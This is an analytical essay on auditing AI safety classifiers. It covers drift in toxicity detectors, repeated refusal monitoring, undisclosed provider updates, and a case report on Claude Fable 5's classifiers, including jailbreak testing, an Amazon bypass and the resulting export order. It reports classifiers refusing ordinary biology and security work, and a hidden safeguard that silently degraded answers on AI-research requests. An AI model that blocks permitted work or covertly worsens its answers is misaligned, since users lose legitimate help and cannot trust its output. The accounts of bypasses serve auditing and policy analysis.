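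| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a detector to test or to compare with others | 83 |
| To grade language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in public debate | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As an object of criticism | 18 |

Besides results that couldn't be compared over time, they found claims that Perspective couldn't support. Some researchers used it to study political incivility, for example, but on tweets by members of Congress its F1 score against human judgements never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. Outsiders could measure its bias against some groups but couldn't explain it. Some developers also used Perspective to filter a language model's training data, and researchers used it to grade language models. If it does both for the same model, its filtering mistakes don't lower the model's grade.

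Some new tests also reuse old scores. For example, Harsh and colleagues' benchmark for guard models relies largely on RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective's scores. If they used the scores that came with the dataset, the retrained Perspective probably wouldn't give many of the same "harmful" labels, and a guard that disagrees with those labels may be right.

Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each query, because Perspective has no public version number. If Jigsaw retrained the model during those three months, the archive contains scores from more than one version. It also contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the texts have since disappeared from their original platforms. But the archive includes RealToxicityPrompts,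 so anyone can measure the drift between 2020 and 2026.

They add that Perspective's failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an obvious replacement for Perspective, offers an alias called "omni-moderation-latest". A business that requests the alias instead of a dated model may later get a different model without changing its own software.

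### Repeating a test on a schedule

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly sends the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages to several AI services and publishes the results. The pages cover 421 topics. Most of the topics come from the Pew Research Center's list of public issues, and 20 are heavily censored on the Chinese web. The researchers use one fixed revision of each page so that edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

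Only one of the systems tested, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, is a gatekeeper model. The others, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, are general language models that were asked to repeat each page and scored on how often they refused. A refusal can come from a separate filter or from the language model's own training, so these refusal rates measure the whole product rather than a guard alone.

The endpoint received the pages weekly in the summer of 2025 and flagged 2.4% of them, or about 75. Four fifths of the flags were for violence. One flagged page, about Joe Biden's family, described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. Dai and colleagues report that the endpoint stayed constant between OpenAI's public updates, but they count 92 pages (2.95%) on which its verdicts were inconsistent, more than it flagged in a typical week. The 92 probably include differences from an older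 OpenAI moderation model, which they ran on the same pages. In that case, a business that switched models would have seen verdicts change on roughly 2.95% of the pages. Otherwise, the endpoint's verdicts must have changed without an update, and the steady overall rate hid the changes.

Among the language models, GPT-4.1 was the least consistent, with mixed results on 173 pages. Between 18 August and 1 September, its refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the Israel increase reflects at most four more refusals, and the GPT-5 increase reflects two. Across 52 categories and several models, a few jumps of that size could be chance.

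Dai and colleagues therefore ran four of the pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Result in the regular runs | Explicit refusals in 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The third row is the most useful for auditors. A page that GPT-4.1 refuses three times in four will still get through a single run a quarter of the time, so one run per page can miss a restriction or make it look as if a policy has changed. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. That is plausible, but they did the extra runs only after the increase, and without 100 runs from before it we can't tell how large it was. They report no extra runs for Israel, so that finding is weaker. They note that Texas legislators were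 debating abortion medication that week, but say they can only speculate about a connection.

Running all the language models weekly would cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year, and repeating each run 100 times could raise that above $1 million. Repetition is much cheaper for guards because OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and a downloaded guard costs only the computing time. An auditor of guards can also copy the rest of the design, including frozen texts, dated results and a page such as "Skilled worker" that should never cause a refusal.

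### What providers disclose about updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can learn about changes to AI systems from public documents. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and that the provider doesn't disclose. An unannounced change to a safety classifier qualifies even if the system's language model stays the same.

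Nine providers of general language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, averaged 44% of the maximum score on up to 29 questions.

| Practice | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offer model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Publish release notes or a change log | 8 |
| Publish safety measurements | 7 |
| Mark which changes affect safety | 2 |
| Name the exact version that they evaluated | 1 |
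| Let outsiders verify that the version in use is the one evaluated | 0 |
| Tie their content policy to a particular version | 0 |

Providers generally announce new models and prices but are less consistent about announcing changes in behaviour. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. A careful customer could have followed these releases on DeepSeek's public list, but could not have detected them from the name alone.

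One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. A zero means that they found no public document, but the company may still keep records. The study didn't score guard models separately, but it still matters for them because a provider can replace the filter in front of a language model without changing the model's name. The same model name can also come with different filters. For instance, Azure filters requests to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't apply that filter. An auditor who records only "GPT-5" therefore hasn't recorded which filter was in use.

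Repeated testing also requires the provider's continued permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might include benchmarking. They propose legal protection for people who test in good faith and in the public interest. The risk may be tolerable for a one-off audit, but a researcher who plans to test a service every week for years has more to lose if the provider closes the account.

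### One audit, a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a bias audit to see whether its findings still held. The study tested general language models, not guards. Models from five providers read a startup pitch, then decided whether to invest and how much. To compare models and dates, Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied only the founder's name and university. The study made 248,400 calls over 13 months, starting with four models in September 2025. Most calls came in a final round in October 2026, which used six different pitches.

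A year later only one of the four, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way under the same name. Facchini sent it identical prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for French names over white American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the university figure was 0.38, a much smaller change than the one over the year.

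This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the model's behaviour changed. The nine effects that Facchini measured changed as a group by more than chance easily explains (p = 0.005). But none changed significantly by itself under the stricter test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls. Facchini also settled on the hypothesis after seeing the data, and the 2025 responses have no record of which model produced them.

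The newer models still favoured elite founders, but not always in the same way. Among founders who got money from DeepSeek's older model, those from elite universities received €30,435 more on average. With its successor, the difference was €9,403. An auditor who checked only that figure would have reported an improvement, even though the gap in the chance of getting any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. An update to a guard could similarly block fewer harmless requests but send many more to a slow human review. Repeat audits of a guard should therefore count warnings, delays and rerouted requests as well as blocks.

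Facchini also read the providers' policies and contracts. The notice they promise before retiring a model ranges from none to six months, and none of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the six in their policies. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic promises that its dated models won't change, but the promise doesn't cover safety filters, and in July 2026 it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and the same weights. New York accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

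### Updating a guard without losing the evidence

Providers have to keep updating their guards. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) explains that people invent new slurs and give old words new meanings, so a detector that never changes gradually misses more abuse and wrongly flags more harmless posts. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech that changes over time and found that their results didn't match those on fixed benchmarks. A guard can therefore keep a good score on an old test set while getting worse at classifying new posts.

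Attackers change their methods too. When government testers found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic needed to block them quickly. A rule requiring six months' notice of every update would have given attackers six months to use those jailbreaks.

Pinned versions are a compromise in which the provider releases the new model but keeps the old one available under its own name. A deployer can send its own traffic to both, count the decisions that flip, adjust its threshold and switch when it is ready. Hartmann and colleagues include citable versions among their ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, goes further and identifies each version by a content hash, a code computed from the version's files. If anyone alters the files, the code changes, so an auditor can check that a later test uses the same model.

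A guard pinned to one version keeps that version's known weaknesses. That may be acceptable for a toxicity filter but not for a filter that stops people from getting help with chemical weapons. If ten forums stay on five different versions, an auditor also has to test five models instead of one. If a guard reads a written policy, its verdicts can change even when the model is pinned, whenever the deployer edits or even rewords the policy. The deployer therefore has to keep dated copies of its policy and threshold as well.

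A dated change log needn't delay an urgent repair, because the provider can write the entry afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels of disclosure. A large change in what a system can do or refuses to do would require a full new evaluation, and measurable drift on a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component, including a classifier, would require a log entry within a fixed period. The last rule would help most with guards, since even a small edit to a classifier would leave a public record. However, a forum can't learn from an entry such as "improved detection of hate speech" which of its users' posts the classifier will now block. The entry would be far more informative if it included the number of newly blocked and newly allowed items in each language.

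Outsiders can check such claims by rerunning a fixed test set. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of public benchmarks keep a control set, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything else if the control results have changed. The same method works for guard models, with a weekly run to catch unannounced updates.

A provider can train on a fixed test set, and the guard will then look stable or improved on those items while it drifts on everything else. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test items regularly and giving trusted outsiders a secret set, though they accept that neither would solve the problem completely. The provider of a hosted guard receives every item the auditor sends, so a secret set is no longer secret after its first use. Measuring drift requires two verdicts on the same item, and the provider may have trained on that item before the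 second run. If versions are pinned and the old one is still available, the auditor can avoid this problem by sending new items to both versions on the same day. The new items can include this year's slurs, which a fixed set would lack.

Facchini argues that auditors should repeat an audit when the model changes, not after a fixed interval, and that every response should include the version of the model that produced it. This makes more sense than New York's one-year rule, but it relies on the provider to report its changes. Also, if every update cancelled the previous audit, a provider could update its guard each week and dismiss any unfavourable finding as out of date.

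One way to prevent this would be to publish each finding with a limit on drift, so that the finding stands until more than, say, 1% of verdicts on an agreed set have flipped. The limit would have to apply to each group separately. In the example of 4,000 posts, 3% of all verdicts flipped, but 15% of the verdicts on the 400 posts in dialect did.

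## The Claude Fable 5 classifiers, June to August 2026: a case report

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a set of classifiers in front of it. Over the next three months, users, benchmark companies, Amazon and two governments tested the classifiers or ran into their errors. Anthropic changed the classifiers several times during that period. The public record of these events is more detailed than the record for most gatekeeper models.

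Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notify the user. Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of sessions had any requests rerouted.

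### What testers found before the launch

Before the release, Anthropic had several groups attack the cyber safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports the results, mostly from the system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with each model.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
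| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | One working exploit, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
| UK AISI | About two days | A bypass for single questions within hours, later extended to actions in several steps, but no complete attack |

UK AISI got furthest, as government testers had with Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. It warned that these were interim results and that the time it needed doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are. Still, readers of the system card could learn on launch day that a skilled team had got past the cyber classifiers in about an afternoon, at least for single questions.

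All of these groups were looking for misses. Customers found the false positives.

### Harmless requests

Security researchers complained at once. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. SC Media quotes both researchers. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than it would like.

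Companies that benchmark language models then measured the problem more or less by accident, because the classifiers kept interrupting their tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their figures. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, it did so on about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

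Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, once letting Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions.

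These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 5% because that is an average over all users, and most users presumably never ask about viruses or software flaws. The rate for biologists was close to 100%.

The benchmark companies had only ordinary customer access. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of everything sent to Fable 5 so that it could investigate attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester who used it without checking the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

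### The safeguard that gave no notice

One safeguard was invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the 319-page system card about requests to develop frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model. The safeguard would alter the prompt or the model's internal workings, so Fable 5 would give worse answers instead of refusing these requests or passing them on. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

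Anthropic said it imposed the limit because recent models can speed up their own development and because a ban in the terms of service doesn't stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms". A visible block would also have shown such people where the limit was, which is presumably why a company might prefer a hidden one. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research its maker dislikes. After an outcry among researchers, Anthropic made the safeguard visible by 11 June.

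Jonathon Ready, whose article Willison was passing on, had drawn attention to the passage in Anthropic's own document that disclosed this safeguard. Nobody had found it by testing. Black-box access would have been nearly useless here, because the model answers every time and the auditor has no verdicts to count. To detect the limit, an auditor would have had to show that Fable 5's answers on this one subject were worse than they should have been, and the obvious comparison, Mythos 5, was closed to the public. If Anthropic had left the passage out, outsiders would probably still not know about the safeguard.

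### Amazon's report and the export order

In the days after Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. The model was on public sale, so they may well have had no more access than any other customer, but their employer had much better connections.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct what happened next in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived just after 5 p.m., required government approval before any foreign national could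 use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons, not all of them on the record:

- David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. In the account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass which lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition.
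- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos.
- The National Security Agency checked Amazon's findings and concluded that users could indeed strip away the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.
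- The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, as Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported. That would be a reason to restrict Mythos, but it has little to do with Fable 5's classifiers, and Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised it when they discussed the bypass.

People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to every provider would stop all releases of new frontier models.

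More than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic by 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", because other available models could do what had alarmed the White House. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who led the letter effort, said that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully automated attacks. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that America's banks are exposed if European ones can't use the best tools to check their own systems. As an example of what those tools can do, the article reports that Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then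 fixed in one version of Firefox.

The two sides mostly disagree about what the bypass made possible. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon reported that Fable 5 had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and had written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

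If that is right, the claim that Amazon had opened up the full abilities of Mythos was exaggerated. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the results in the report. A technique that works on easy tasks might also work on hard ones, and running the easy tasks on Haiku can't rule that out. To find out, somebody would have to try the technique on requests that only Mythos can fulfil. The National Security Agency may have done so, but neither it nor Amazon has published anything that would let an outsider check.

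The timing is also odd. UK AISI's bypass covered questions about both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had disclosed it on launch day. The US government had taken part in the testing before launch. Amazon's finding was therefore not the first sign that these classifiers could be bypassed, and on Anthropic's description it was no more alarming than UK AISI's. The new element seems to have been a phone call from the head of a very large company. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre, which is part of the same department.

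### The new classifier and the government's test

Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The only figure Anthropic gives for the new classifier is that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%, which would mean at most one miss in 1,000, whereas Anthropic's wording allows almost one in 100.

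We can't learn much even from the correct figure. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. More importantly, the test used the technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to block. Anthropic has published no figure for unseen attacks like those in Apollo Research's retest of Claude Code's permission classifier.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. The public therefore got a miss rate for one known technique but no false positive rate, even though the model already had a reputation for blocking too much.

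CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The verdict on the old safeguards is surprising, since the government had just taken the model off the market because someone had bypassed them. It is also second-hand. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same verdict, but its source is also Anthropic.

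The government doesn't appear to have published any results of its own. On 10 June, two days before the order, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) confirmed that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI also had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting to the White House. Readers can't tell what CAISI's researchers tried, how often they succeeded or whether they sent any harmless requests, though CAISI's opinion of the classifiers may be sound.

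In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties had asked for this kind of information: which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who had carried them out, whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. The letter of 30 June partly answered the last question. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it was based on a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report them and work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The conditions don't seem to have included an error rate, so the next provider still doesn't know how good a classifier has to be.

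Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Herrera and Nolan report that officials at one point wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say can't currently be built.

### A scale for bypasses

Anthropic proposed a way to avoid a repeat. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and in July Anthropic published an early version. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Four scores feed into it:

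- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first item is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. If so, the finding that led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a model would be rated CJS-0, the lowest level.

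That result is convenient for the company that wrote the draft, but it may still be right, since a regulator deciding whether to pull a model should care about what attackers gain. The scale doesn't measure how well a classifier works, though. Anthropic illustrates it with a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The classifier has failed in the same way in both cases. As other companies' models improve, a provider's misses will score lower on this scale even if its filter doesn't improve.

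In the same post, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, which is more useful to auditors. Ransomware and other plainly criminal work are prohibited. Penetration testing (an authorised attack on a client's own systems) and writing exploits are "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 should also block. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", and secure coding, debugging and repairing simple flaws are benign. An outsider can write test requests for each category and count the wrong verdicts. By this list, the block Suiche complained about was an error. The low-risk category is harder to audit because Anthropic says it allows many such requests but blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin, without giving a figure.

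Researchers can also report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The programme doesn't cover harmless requests that get blocked, so users have to complain about those some other way.

### Looser classifiers in August and September

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in response to complaints. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, because its own tests suggested that Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A narrower classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. After the launch, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, its written list of rules, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology requests then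 triggered about 85% fewer handovers to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one user who joked that the model still refused basic questions about human reproduction.

The 85% reduction allows a rough estimate of the first version's precision. If the new classifier still catches every request that the old one was right to block, then at least 85% of the old one's biology blocks were mistakes, and its precision was at most 15%. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published about three weeks later, describes the same improvement as 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. This claim is weaker because it leaves out all professional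 questions, and it wouldn't support the estimate. Neither announcement gives a miss rate. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

Fable 5.1 also brought looser cyber classifiers. Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic changed the rule as well as the model. By September, Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still couldn't write exploits for them. In June, the government had forced Fable 5 off the market over a report that consisted largely of vulnerabilities the model had found.

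Two outside organisations and the testing company Gray Swan attacked the new cyber safeguards, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means the same as in the draft scale, this does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks, which are one level down.

### Showing a passport

Anthropic runs two verification schemes for professionals whose work the classifiers still block. The Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers access to models with fewer cyber safeguards. A life sciences counterpart, developed with the US government, gives approved biologists similar access. This makes sense for dual-use work because an authorised penetration test and a crime can involve identical requests, and a classifier can't tell from the text who is asking or with whose permission. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with the classifiers that check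 coding agents.

The scheme can hinder honest users, as techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) shows. In November techtipsy, a senior engineer, asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. To get an exemption, he would have had to submit an identity document, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention, and Anthropic could still have turned him down. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model on European servers, which confirmed the flaw and helped repair it.

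We can't tell from one angry blog post how often such blocks happen. But Anthropic's list of benign uses includes repairing a simple flaw in your own code, so the engineer shouldn't have needed an exemption. Verification is a poor remedy for an ordinary false positive. It also didn't restrict access to the capability here, since he had another model working on the problem without showing a passport.

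### What it took to get an error fixed

Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible within about two days of the launch, after public protest. It had a new cyber classifier in service 19 days after the export order. Narrowing the biology classifier, which had blocked nearly everyone who asked about biology, took until 59 days after the launch. Providers may fix misses quickly when a government insists and leave false positives to wait, but the difference in speed isn't clean evidence about their motives, because narrowing a classifier without letting dangerous requests through is probably harder than teaching it to block one more technique.

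The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military use of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so nobody can say whether it would have treated OpenAI or Google the same way over the same finding. We also don't know whether their classifiers would have done any better in Amazon's test. Fable 5 has the longest list of known faults partly because so many people were looking for them. And we can't know whether the 18-day order prevented any attacks, or how many flaws went unrepaired because defenders had lost the model.

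It isn't clear that the classifiers are better now than they were in June. They block less, which users wanted, but Anthropic has published no overall miss rate or false positive rate for either version. Outsiders can't compare the two by sending them the same harmless and harmful requests, because Anthropic has replaced the June classifiers and nobody outside the company can run them any more.

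## Whether an open guard helps defenders more than attackers

If Anthropic had published the weights of its June classifiers, auditors could still run them today. Attackers could also run them on their own computers and rehearse attacks where Anthropic couldn't see the attempts. People argued about this trade-off long before machine learning, first over ciphers and then over software.

### What the key would be

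In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key makes a good secret because it is small and easy to change. An army that loses one can pick another the same day, while replacing a secret machine means designing and distributing a new one.

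It isn't obvious which part of a guard would be its key. The weights are billions of numbers, and replacing them means retraining. The threshold is short and easy to change, but a harmful request that scores 0.05 gets through at any sensible threshold. The random seed used in training is a more interesting candidate. Gomez and colleagues retrained toxicity detectors, changing only the seed, and two of them disagreed on about 1 post in 12. A provider could train several versions and keep secret which one is running. But the two detectors agreed on the other 11 posts, so they presumably shared many mistakes, and each new key would require a training run.

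An attacker needs an input that the guard gets wrong. Every guard has many such inputs, and the provider doesn't know most of them and can't quickly change which ones they are. A closed guard's security therefore depends partly on attackers not finding these inputs, which is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs warned against. The closest equivalent to a cryptographic key is probably a user's credential, as in Anthropic's verification schemes, because a provider can revoke it without changing the model.

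Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should not rely on secrecy, but this doesn't mean every guard should be open. A provider whose guard already relies on secrecy may still make it less secure by publishing it.

### Anderson's symmetry

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued that, under ideal conditions, publication makes no difference. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from the theory of how software becomes more reliable. Testers find the easy bugs first, so progress slows down. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which the remaining bugs cause failures is roughly

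failure rate ≈ K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find. The same t hours of testing do only t/λ hours' worth of work, so more bugs remain. But the attacker also works λ times more slowly, and finds failures at a rate of

(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

The two effects cancel. Openness speeds up attackers and helps defenders exactly as much.

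Anderson didn't think real systems behave like this. The result assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. It is useful for showing which departures from these assumptions matter.

Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's is only about 1 in 1,000. A guard is close to this extreme, because even at a 1% miss rate it would miss a practically unlimited number of possible requests. Fixing misses one at a time won't eliminate them, whether the guard is open or closed.

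### Swire's conditions

More than twenty years before he criticised the export order on Fable 5, the legal scholar Peter Swire asked when disclosure helps security. His model has two variables: how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

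Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises when secrecy and disclosure help defenders. Secrecy works best against a first attack, such as a raid on a military base, and less well if attackers can probe a defence repeatedly with little effort. Disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users and nobody can tell only the friendly ones about a flaw or order every user to install the fix.

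Open-weight guards fit that last description well. Meta can't order the businesses that downloaded Llama Guard to do anything, and it may not know who they are. A moderation API provider can fix the model for every customer at once without announcing the flaw, so secrecy harms its customers less.

*Re* (Aitel, 2004), a post on a security mailing list, quotes Dave Aitel's objection to Swire's distinction between first and repeated attacks, along with Swire's reply. Aitel had argued that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary and never needs more than one copy. Swire answered that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel's argument applies to a guard that attackers can download. Swire's reply applies to a hosted guard, but only if the provider limits or watches the attempts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Keeping the weights secret protects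 a moderation service much less if anyone can query it freely and nobody checks for suspicious patterns.

Swire also considered how much an attacker learns from each attempt, which he called L (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004). L is higher for a guard that includes a score in its response than for one that only refuses. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on AI research would have revealed almost nothing to attackers or auditors until Anthropic made it visible.

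### What a slow repair does to the symmetry

Guards violate Anderson's assumption of immediate repair more clearly than his other assumptions. Changing a classifier usually means collecting examples, retraining it and checking that it hasn't begun to block harmless requests. Anthropic needed weeks to replace its cyber classifier, even under an export order.

A simple model shows how much this delay matters. Suppose attackers find a particular weakness at rate a and defenders find it at rate b, and a repair takes a time d after defenders find it. Openness multiplies both rates by λ. The chance that the repair is in place before attackers find the weakness is

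P = b / (a + b) × e^(−λad)

The first factor is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the second is the chance that attackers don't find it during the wait. The invented figures below are based on attackers taking 40 weeks on average to find a flaw in a closed guard, defenders taking 10, and openness making both five times faster.

| | Immediate repair | Repair in one day | Repair in four weeks |
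|---|---|---|---|
| Closed guard | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Open guard | 80% | 79% | 49% |

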